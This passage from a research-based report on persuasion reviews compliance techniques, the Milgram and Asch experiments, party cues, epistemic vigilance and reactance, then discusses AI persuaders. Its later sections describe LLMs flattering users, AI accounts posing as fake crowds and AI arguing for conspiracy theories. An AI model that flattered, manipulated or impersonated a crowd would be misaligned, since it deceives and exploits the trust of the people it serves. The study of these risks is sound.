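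Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*. Their preregistered meta-analysis of 52 experiments also found a sizeable average effect, of 0.44 standard deviations. But they judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and those averaged 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. So the phrase may have no effect, or one nearly as large as the average across all 52 experiments. They also estimated that if researchers published every result, only about 6% of studies like these would find a significant effect, compared with the 5% that would find one by chance if the phrase did nothing.

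### Milgram's experiments on authority

The most famous evidence on authority comes from Stanley Milgram, who in 1961 and 1962 recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. An experimenter in a grey lab coat seated each participant at a machine with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and told them to give a man in the next room a stronger shock each time he made a mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If participants hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with up to four set phrases, finally telling them they had no choice.

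In the standard version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts despite the man's screams. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, note that this was about 500 times the share psychiatrists had predicted. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and obedience varied enormously between them. Across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues could compare, 43.6% of 740 participants went all the way. Some of the results:

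| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the man's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| The man is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "participants" refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

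These results suggest that obedience depended heavily on the experimenter staying in the room and giving clear, consistent orders. The prestige of the institution seems to have mattered less. Full obedience dropped to 19 of 40 people when Milgram moved the study from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, and textbooks often attribute the drop to the setting. But the setting was not among the eight factors that Haslam and colleagues found to reliably affect obedience. FORRT's *Behavioral Study of obedience* reports that a 2025 replication by Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues also found no significant effect of either the location or the stated purpose.

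### Would people still obey?

Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure, so in 2009 Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be let out. 70% of his participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's study. With 40 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of about 30 percentage points, though Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* describes the two rates as almost the same.

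In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues used a similar short procedure in Poland. The British Psychological Society reports that 90% of their 80 participants pressed all ten switches. This figure isn't comparable with Milgram's 62.5%, because many of his participants refused only after 150 volts. The psychologist Dave Nussbaum told Quartz that the lower voltage makes the result less impressive.

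In a Polish experiment reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), some participants taught the man the material before testing him. Of these, 77.5% reached 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who only tested him, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had told everyone at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment, so fear of losing money can't explain why so many continued.

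### What critics make of the results

Some of Milgram's participants may have seen through the deception. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues analysed an unpublished study by his assistant. In 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, people who fully believed the shocks were painful stopped at a lower average voltage than those who had doubts. If some participants did see through the deception, Milgram's headline obedience rates overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone on request.

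Other critics question whether participants were obeying orders at all. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, suggest that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research worthwhile. This would explain why the first three phrases, which were closer to requests, often worked, while the explicit order to continue always led to refusal. Direct tests have given mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, found in two studies using an online task modelled on Milgram's that people continued for longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not reproduce this.

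Grzyb and Dolinski reject this explanation, citing research in which people obeyed just as much when the study was supposedly a marketing test. They also point out that the last phrase contradicted the promise that participants could leave, which could explain why it failed.

Another possibility is that participants were afraid of a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis of Milgram's data that grouped versions of the experiment by whether stopping meant openly defying the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants continued to the end when stopping required open defiance, and 11% when it didn't.

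If Haslam and Reicher are right, the experimenter convinced people that the shocks served a good cause, and they might still believe that after going home. If people were instead avoiding a scene, he made it awkward to refuse without changing their minds, so his influence would fade once he left the room.

### Costly requests and combined techniques

These techniques look useful when the request asks little of people. The published averages correspond to a rise in compliance of about 12 points for the door-in-the-face technique, and about 20 for the low-ball and for reminding people that they are free to refuse. But the rise is only about 5 points, not clearly different from zero, for the door-in-the-face when researchers check whether people keep their word, and for the reminder when they count only the better studies.

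Low-balling seems to fail when the cost rises a lot. In a study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, researchers asked people for $2 for the American Cancer Society, and 26% gave it. Others agreed to a smaller sum before hearing that the researchers wanted $2 in total. The share who gave was 41% when the first request was $1.50, 19% when it was $1 and 11% when it was 50 cents. Each of these groups had about 37 people, so the individual figures are unreliable. But Burger and Caputo identified five studies, including this one, where the cost rose by at least half, and in four of them low-balling did not increase compliance. Across all five, 28% complied after a low-ball and 36% without one, though the difference could be due to chance.

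A technique can greatly increase compliance without making people agree to large requests. In a study by Robert-Vincent Joule, 75% of smokers who were low-balled agreed to go without tobacco for a time, compared with 4% of a control group of 24. So the technique can sometimes get people to do something unpleasant. Requests for money seem to work best when the sum is small. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* covers requests for an odd amount, such as 37 cents, which are meant to stop people from refusing automatically. The average correlation between using the technique and giving was 0.27, and the technique worked better when people asked for less.

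Milgram's participants did something much harder than giving away change. But they did it in a laboratory, where an experimenter kept urging them to continue when they objected, and few salespeople can create those conditions.

These averages don't show that the techniques' effects add up when combined, because each average comes from studies of a single technique. Burger and Caputo, for example, excluded variations on the basic low-ball. Suppose a third of people agree to a plain request, one technique raises that to 54%, and another to 45%. If the techniques win over entirely different people, using both raises agreement to 66%. If they work independently, some people would yield to either, and the total is 62%. If everyone who yields to the second would also have yielded to the first, the total is 54%, and the second adds nothing.

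An experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 54%. The largest group in any of the 19 low-ball studies had 160 people. Techniques could also interfere with each other. For instance, a reminder that people are free to refuse might weaken an appeal to authority.

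## How far do people follow the crowd, the experts and their party?

Cialdini's list includes social proof, the tendency to do what others are doing. The others may be strangers in a room, the world's climate scientists or the leaders of one's own party. People can follow a group because they take its view as evidence of what is true, which psychologists call informational influence. They can also follow it to avoid standing out, which is called normative influence and needn't change their private beliefs.

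### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch, and heard most of them answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People almost never made mistakes without this pressure, but Asch's 123 participants gave the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, or four or five of the 12 on average. About a quarter of participants never followed the group.

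Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, ranging from zero to 60%, and the strictest repeats of Asch's procedure averaged 25%. Conformity was higher in countries that valued the group over the individual, and it had declined in the United States since the 1950s.

Conformity seems not to have declined much elsewhere. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on a Swiss university campus and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid participants a small reward of one franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. Nobody knows what effect a large reward would have.

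Franzen and Mader then had the same groups answer five political questions aloud. When the rest of the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader consider this astonishingly close to the error rate for lines, but that rate is measured against people who make almost no mistakes without pressure, whereas the 38 points is the gap between people pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points. The questions were also general, and the students may rarely have thought about them.

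### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

Researchers tested whether people believe what they say in these groups by letting some of them answer privately after hearing the others. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which people gave the group's wrong answer 43% of the time in public and 12.5% in private. People who faced no pressure made errors 1% of the time, so privacy removed nearly three quarters of the effect. In another study the rate fell less, from 58% to 33%.

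Someone who writes down an answer while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and so resist the group, which would make the group's influence on private answers look smaller than it is. Sowden and colleagues avoided this by having everyone type some answers and speak others. Participants judged the shade of a grey square on a fine scale. Some of the group's influence appeared only in public, and some persisted in private. But the study had only 21 participants, all women.

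Comparisons of public and private answers within a single study suggest that much of the conformity Asch found was people saying things they didn't believe. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments with public and private answers, but that is weaker evidence, because only 14 of their 133 experiments used private answers, and those differed from the rest in other ways.

Opinions may be easier to change than judgements of line length, because they can't be checked by measuring. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), 38% of participants changed their view of a local political issue after discussing it with a group for 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. The experiment had just 58 participants, and a discussion supplies arguments as well as social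 pressure. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes changed after they met a group that unanimously disagreed with them, and the changes persisted afterwards.

### Towels and electricity

Outside the laboratory, a persuader can usually only tell people what others do. Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested this in an American hotel in a 2008 study. About 35% of guests reused their towels when a card in the bathroom asked them to help the environment, and 44% did when the card said that most other guests reused theirs. In 2014 Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter reported two experiments in German hotels that found no such advantage. When a later analysis pooled the American experiments with the attempts to repeat them, the card about other guests still did better. The effect is therefore probably real on average, but it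 may not appear in a particular hotel.

The evidence on electricity is much stronger. Opower sent American households reports that compared their energy use with that of similar homes nearby. Hunt Allcott's 2011 analysis covered randomised trials with about 600,000 households and found that the reports cut electricity use by an average of 2%. The heaviest users cut theirs by about 6%, while the lightest users hardly changed theirs. These figures come from meter readings, so they don't depend on people remembering their electricity use correctly or reporting it honestly.

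However, the reports also included advice on saving energy, so we can't attribute the whole saving to the comparison with neighbours. Allcott later found that the first trials had overstated how well the programme would work in other places. Even the original 2% is a much weaker effect than the one in Asch's experiment, though it is worthwhile for a letter. It also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, since a household can turn down the heating without thinking any differently about energy.

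### What the experts think

Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so the views of climate scientists should count as evidence. Around 97% or more of the relevant research supports the conclusion that humans are causing climate change, and the public tends to underestimate this level of agreement. Many campaigners have therefore hoped that announcing the figure would change people's beliefs, which would then increase their support for action.

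The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024), with 10,527 participants. Before seeing any message, they estimated on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed. A third of them then read that 97% do, a third read an unrelated message, and the rest read an extended version. The effects of the 97% message, compared with the unrelated one, were:

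| Outcome | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The first effect is the largest, but it partly reflects memory, because people had just read the number they were then asked for. The effect on belief in human causation was about a fifth as large. A d of 0.10 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile. For support for public action, the data slightly favoured no effect. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of American studies, had found a similar pattern.

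These results resemble the corrections of Trump's claims, which also changed what people knew more than what they wanted. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that support for action is too remote from the message for one reading to change it. Their participants came from social media, and 68% had a degree, so many probably accepted the science already, which left little room for their views to change. The extended version also told people that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. They had already guessed 84%, and the added figure made no further difference to their worry or support for action.

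The message didn't backfire among people on the political right or people who distrust climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, because they started further from the truth.

### Receive, accept, sample

Party leaders are a different kind of authority, because the same endorsement can attract one half of the public and repel the other. The standard account of how their signals spread is John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message affects a person's answer to a survey question in three steps:

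1. **Receive.** The person has to come across the message and understand it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to do so.
2. **Accept.** The person then takes the message on board or rejects it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to notice that a message conflicts with their values, often because they know which party is behind it, and so to reject it.
3. **Sample.** Asked for an opinion, people don't look up a fixed answer. They respond on the basis of whichever considerations come to mind, usually the most recent or familiar.

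The first two steps give a simple formula for the chance that a message changes someone:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept given receipt)

Political attention raises the first probability and lowers the second. With invented but plausible numbers for a message from the opposing party:

| Political attention | P(receive) | P(accept given receipt) | P(change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
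| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

People who pay moderate attention change their opinions most, because they hear the message but don't know enough to reject it. The least attentive would be easy to persuade, but most of them never hear the message. The most attentive hear nearly everything and reject it.

Who moves most depends on how many people receive the message and whether party leaders agree. If a message is so prominent that 90% of every group receives it, the least attentive move most, with a probability of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If leaders of both parties agree, nobody has a party reason to reject the message, so acceptance might be 0.8 in every group. The most attentive would then move most, again with a probability of 0.72. When leaders disagree, attentive supporters of the two parties should move apart. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical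 Research* (2014) cites evidence consistent with this. Where leaders openly disagree, the gap between Republicans and Democrats tends to be wider among people with a college education, who are better at recognising party cues.

The sampling step makes the effect on measured opinion smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose a voter has four considerations against a new tax and one in favour, and answers a survey according to whichever comes to mind first. Her chance of saying yes is 20%. If she accepts one more argument in favour, it rises to two in six, or 33%. A neighbour who has thought more about the tax has 16 considerations against it and four in favour, so he also starts at 20%. The same argument raises his chance to only 5 in 21, or 24%. Well-informed people can therefore be hard to move even if they accept every argument they hear.

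### Following the leader

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that voters mostly adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support, rather than choosing politicians for their positions. This gives leaders more power to change opinions. Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions. As the issue became prominent, voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them, and more often adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred. Voters did, however, judge politicians on their performance, such as the state of the economy.

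Repeated interviews can show which opinion changed first, but they can't rule out that something else changed both. Donald Trump had often taken both sides of an issue, so *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) could truthfully tell some people that he supported a policy and others that he opposed it. The experiment assigned people at random to hear one of these statements or nothing about his position, and asked whether they supported the policy. Republicans moved towards his stated position whether it was conservative or liberal. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

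The second group's result is consistent with Zaller's model. In that model, the least attentive citizens hardly change their opinions because they rarely receive the message. But the experiment's participants were all given the message, so the probability of receiving it was close to one. Under that condition, the model predicts that people who know the least will change their opinions most.

There are limits to how far people follow a leader, though. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, a follow-up that used the same design, found that when a leader broke with the party's usual line, people followed less on issues that mattered to them personally. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that a party's endorsement had much less influence once people learned that lobbyists and donors were behind it. Following a party can also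 be reasonable, since someone who shares most of its aims has some reason to trust it on a policy she hasn't studied.

### When the argument and the leader disagree

People can follow their party's leader and still respond to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side from the message. Learning the leader's position changed people's attitudes, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded participants who weren't told that position. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and confirmed the result.

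Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 5 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 8. Someone who gets both ends up 3 points lower instead of 8, so the argument worked even though it can look as if it failed.

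This result is a problem for the second step of Zaller's model. If attentive people reject messages because they know which side their party is on, then telling people their party's position should make them reject more, and it didn't. Moderately attentive people might still change their views most for a different reason, such as the number of considerations that well-informed people already hold. Zaller's model explains who hears a message more reliably than it explains why some people who hear it don't change their views.

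The experiment's conditions also favored arguments more than ordinary politics does. Participants had to read the message, whereas in ordinary life party loyalty affects which channels people watch. They also saw the leaders' positions without the reasons and talking points that friendly media would supply. The experiment measured average effects on attitudes in a survey, so it doesn't show that an argument could persuade someone to vote against their party.

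### Persuading without a group, or with an imitation of one

A persuader who belongs to no group loses some influence, but perhaps not much. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. People trusted a messenger from their own party 1.0 to 1.3 points more on a scale from 0 to 10 than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher. A neutral messenger should lose less support than that, because the experiment compared people's own party with the opposing one.

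Having no party can even help a source persuade people. *Endorsements vs. information*, which reports a series of experiments on COVID-19 messages, found that endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement divided the parties. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised people's intention to get vaccinated and rarely divided them.

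Presenting itself as human also seems to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues had two chatbots make the same case for lower college fees for immigrants, one introducing itself as a human and the other as an AI. Their effects were the same to within about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, compared with an overall effect of 0.36 points.

An outsider can't easily make people afraid to disagree in front of others. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and privacy removed most of the conformity in Asch's experiment. An outsider can still truthfully report what experts, neighbours or party leaders think, and so use their standing instead of its own. The 27-country experiment suggests that this changes beliefs a little but barely changes support for action.

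A persuader has more options if it can imitate a group, as psychologists have done for decades. In the 1950s Richard Crutchfield seated people in separate booths and showed them fake answers attributed to the others. Of 50 people who saw such answers, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of 40 people who answered alone. Participants didn't have to meet the group or hear it speak, so many AI accounts could pose as a crowd in the same way, as a later section discusses.

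It is unclear how much more persuasive a larger crowd of fake accounts would be. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) analysed 125 experiments that used Asch's line-judging task. For people who answered privately in booths, its estimates imply that each extra member of the majority added about 0.12 standard deviations to conformity. But only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers, and apart from one of Asch's, none had a majority of more than nine. The estimate can't be extrapolated to ten thousand accounts, because conformity has an upper limit.

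The imitation also has to be convincing. In Bond and Smith's American studies, people conformed less to a majority from a group they didn't belong to, and a Bosnian experiment described in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found the same. Bond also notes that a majority can lose nearly all its influence when there is even some dissent, and in most public arguments somebody dissents. An imitator would have to hide the dissenters or drown them out, which is harder than adding one more voice to the majority.

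## How do people guard against being persuaded?

A fake crowd persuades only people who don't realise it is fake, and people do check what others tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans couldn't rely on each other for information as much as they do without some protection against lies and mistakes. They call the mental checks that provide this protection epistemic vigilance.

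### What people check

Sperber and colleagues begin by distinguishing understanding a message from accepting it. In their account, a listener works out what the speaker means and, at the same time, assesses whether to believe it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going, usually without noticing, and take more care when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

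People check whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and the answer can depend on the subject. A friend may give reliable advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. People also compare what they hear with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies that young, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues think this comparison takes little effort, because understanding a statement already brings some relevant beliefs to mind.

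An argument can persuade people even when they don't fully trust the speaker. For example, someone who doubts that Steve has a girlfriend may change his mind when a friend points out that Steve keeps travelling to New York. He doesn't have to rely on her opinion, because he can judge for himself whether the trips suggest a girlfriend.

Some of these abilities appear early. Children notice at 16 months when someone misuses a familiar word, and three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before. By four, they can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

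People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which even trained people did poorly, and others in which adults failed to spot lies told by three-year-olds. Vigilance therefore depends mostly on knowing something about the subject or the speaker's record, and a listener who knows neither has little to check a claim against.

Distrust of a source can also wear off. Suppose an article would raise support for a policy by 10 points, but the gain shrinks to 3 when readers learn afterward that a lobbyist wrote it. If they later remember the arguments better than they remember who wrote them, the gain may grow to 5. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In a meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that it occurred when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong effect at first. It was larger when people learned the reason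 after reading the message, and when they were more able or motivated to think about what they read.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed in the early 1990s that people automatically believe a statement when they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards. In one experiment, participants trying to learn words from Hopi, a Native American language, read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. The researchers sometimes distracted them while they processed the TRUE or FALSE. As Gilbert's team predicted, distraction led people to remember false statements as true.

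Sperber and colleagues point out that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. If they forgot the label, they might have guessed "true" because people don't usually assert things for no reason. If distraction made them forget a third of the labels and they guessed "true" each time they forgot, they would misremember a third of the false statements as true and none of the true ones as false, even if they hadn't believed any of the false statements when they read them.

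In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. People may still lean towards believing what they hear, especially about things that don't matter to them. Sperber and colleagues accept that such a bias may exist and consider it reasonable, since most communication is honest. The experiments on repetition mostly used trivia too, so participants may have been at their least vigilant.

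### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are hard to mislead and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. He calls the checks "open vigilance", because he thinks their main purpose is to let people accept more information than they safely could otherwise. His argument has roughly five steps:

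1. Communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers on average. If listening did more harm than good, people would have evolved to ignore each other.
2. Humans depend on communication far more than other apes do, so they must have evolved good ways of telling useful messages from harmful ones.
3. When people have no good reason to trust a message that conflicts with their views, they reject it. Their usual mistake is therefore to reject something true.
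4. Politicians and advertisers can rarely give a mass audience such reasons, because its members don't know them and can't argue back.
5. Mass persuasion should therefore mostly fail, and history shows that it does.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier illustrates the first step with gazelles, some of which jump on the spot when packs of dogs hunt them. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can infer from the jumping that they would lose the chase. Even enemies can therefore communicate if the signal is hard to fake. For the second step, he contrasts humans with chimpanzees, which usually ignore a person who points to where something is.

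Mercier also cites experiments with logic and maths problems that most people get wrong while feeling sure they are right, yet they readily change their minds when someone shows them a good argument. Vigilance therefore doesn't just make people stubborn. Harkness (2020), reviewing the book for the magazine UnHerd, describes a finding by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi that the most trusting people were also the best at judging whom to trust. Mercier thinks this is because people learn whom to trust by trusting and sometimes getting it wrong. But the finding is a correlation, and trusting more is also less risky for people who are already good judges of character.

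### Where the argument is weakest

The evolutionary premise allows more deception than Mercier's conclusion suggests, because it requires only that listeners benefit on average. If 95 of every 100 messages each bring a listener one unit of benefit, and the other five each do her ten units of harm, she still gains 45 units by listening to all of them. Liars could therefore do well in such a population without people evolving to stop listening.

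These checks also evolved in a world different from the modern one. Mercier accepts this but thinks the difference does limited harm. He compares it to diet, estimating that although cheap food is everywhere, most overweight people exceed their calorie target by only about 10%. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since a small daily excess can still damage health over many years.

His claim that people mostly err by rejecting the truth is hard to test. He notes that people who believe false claims about vaccines or elections have usually heard the accurate version and rejected it. But they have also accepted a false version, so they could be called either stubborn or gullible. People with no firm view are a better test. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory changed their beliefs about as much when an AI argued for it as when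 it argued against it.

Deceivers can also fake the signs of trustworthiness that people look for. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson would greet strangers in New York and Philadelphia as if he knew them, then ask whether they trusted him with their watch. Some handed it over and never saw it again. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a man posing as a doctor who had lost his wallet. He says both tricks worked because it is awkward to call a respectable-looking person a fraud. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* replies that people are often reluctant to challenge social conventions like this one, which gives deceivers many opportunities.

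The same review suggests that vigilance may produce better deceivers. It cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh's theory of how shamans convince others that they can deal with the invisible forces behind illness or bad weather. Because shamans compete for believers, their performances become more elaborate. In another example, members of blacksmith clans in West Africa work to maintain others' belief in their spiritual power, although they generally believe in it themselves.

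Mercier discounts many apparent successes of persuasion. He says an advertisement that gets people to switch between nearly identical detergents hasn't really persuaded them of anything. According to UnHerd, he thinks flat-earthers keep their belief separate from the rest of their lives. He also points out that someone who saw their boss shredding incriminating documents would probably be too frightened to talk, whereas people who say the CIA organised the September 11 attacks seem unafraid of the agency.

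These observations suggest that some professed beliefs are shallow. But shallow beliefs can still change what people buy or how they vote, which is what many persuaders want. If only deep changes of belief count as success, the claim that mass persuasion fails is much easier to defend but less useful for judging a persuader's influence.

The evidence from campaigns supports a narrower version of Mercier's thesis, in which people are hard to persuade mainly when they have strong views or a party label to follow. Some groups may weaken their members' vigilance. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses believers who seem to have given up checking claims and don't welcome dissenters.

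### Recognising a sales pitch

People judge a message differently once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out this idea in 1994 as the persuasion knowledge model. People gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to respond in a way that suits their own goals. For example, a customer at a car dealership may recognise "another buyer is interested" as a way of hurrying her and ignore it. She may also think less of the salesman but still buy the car, because his tactic has no bearing on the car's quality.

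*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people resist more and judge the marketer's actions less favourably. The results varied too much for a single figure to summarise the effect. Persuasion knowledge hurt marketers more when the pitch seemed personalised or the product was unfamiliar. The effect was weaker when shoppers were very involved in the decision, perhaps because they were judging the product itself.

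### Reacting against pressure

People can also resist persuasion because they feel pushed. Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance holds that people become motivated to restore their freedom to act when it is threatened (*A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*). Someone who reads that she must stop drinking may drink anyway, find alcohol more appealing or dismiss the author as foolish. The theory predicts that she will react more strongly the more she values the freedom to drink.

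Researchers long had no good way to measure reactance, but they now usually measure it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains supported this approach. In studies of health messages, forceful versions give commands, while milder ones use words such as "could" or "consider", according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. The number of forceful features didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so softening one word may not help much.

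*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that forceful language correlated with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). Both correlated negatively with persuasion (−0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts). Whether the message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference to people's reactance.

Multiplying these correlations gives a rough estimate of how much forceful language reduces persuasion. The reduction through anger is 0.21 × 0.23, or about 0.05, and through negative thoughts it is 0.17 × 0.18, or about 0.03. Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so the total is probably between 0.05 and 0.08. If about half of the audience agrees overall, a forceful message would persuade 5 to 8 fewer people per hundred than a mild one. That is a little less than the typical difference between two versions of a message in O'Keefe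 and Hoeken's review.

The real effect could be smaller, because some people may have got angry because they already disliked the advice. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* found that insults and poor arguments also produce anger and negative thoughts, so these reactions aren't specific to threats to freedom. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 results on health messages, covering 10,658 people. The findings broadly fitted reactance theory but varied considerably between studies.

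A chatbot can easily avoid this problem by being polite, but so can a human. Also reminding people that they are free to refuse may add little.

### Do these checks work on machines?

A gazelle's high jump is a reliable sign of health because a sick gazelle can't do it. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that many signs of a trustworthy human are informative for the same reason, but that LLMs can produce them with almost no effort. A person who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, but an LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A person who patiently helps a stranger gives up time and probably means well, while an LLM is helpful because its developers trained it to be.

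Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". They are honest because the LLM really is fluent and helpful and has no visible motive, such as a sales commission. They are non-signals because they aren't evidence of the same things as they would be in a human. People discount an advertiser's boasts because they know boasting takes little effort and the advertiser wants their money. An LLM's answer looks as if it took effort and responds to the user's question, so Maynard thinks it may not arouse the same suspicion.

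Maynard suggests two further ways in which people might lower their guard. They may ask the LLM whether an argument is good instead of checking it themselves. Training can also make LLMs flatter their users. He cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Flattery from a human is often easier to spot because its purpose is obvious.

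All this is a hypothesis, and Maynard wrote in January 2026 that nobody had tested it directly. He proposes several tests:

- People should find AI-written text more credible than equally fluent human writing, whether or not it is accurate.
- Adding hesitation or expressions of doubt to an LLM's answers should reduce this advantage.
- An LLM that states the limits of its knowledge should lead people to misjudge its reliability less.
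- People should notice flattery less often when it comes from an LLM than when it comes from a human.

He suggests, more tentatively, that well-educated users might be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are confident they would notice a problem. He admits that their experience with AI could instead make them better judges.

Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when people know the subject well, face an important decision, compare several sources or have been warned that the AI may mislead them. The effect also depends on what people do when nothing makes them suspicious. Maynard assumes that they provisionally accept what they hear, whereas Mercier thinks that they reject claims that conflict with their views unless they have a good reason to accept them. The two accounts differ less on subjects where people have no view to defend, so Maynard's hypothesis is most plausible there.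 The hypothesis would also fit a finding, described in a later section, that participants couldn't tell a persuader's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

The lack of a visible motive can't explain all of an LLM's influence. In experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 changed attitudes even though it argued against each participant's position, which presumably made its aim clear to most of them. Transcripts studied by Wardle, Brown and Scales also show that people don't treat every AI as a trustworthy expert.

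### Can people learn to discount AI?

People learn much of their scepticism. Maynard acknowledges that they became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century and might adapt to AI in a similar way. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) describes marketers' own activity as a major source of this learning, although the relationship isn't linear. If people do adapt to AI in the same way, its persuasive advantage could shrink.

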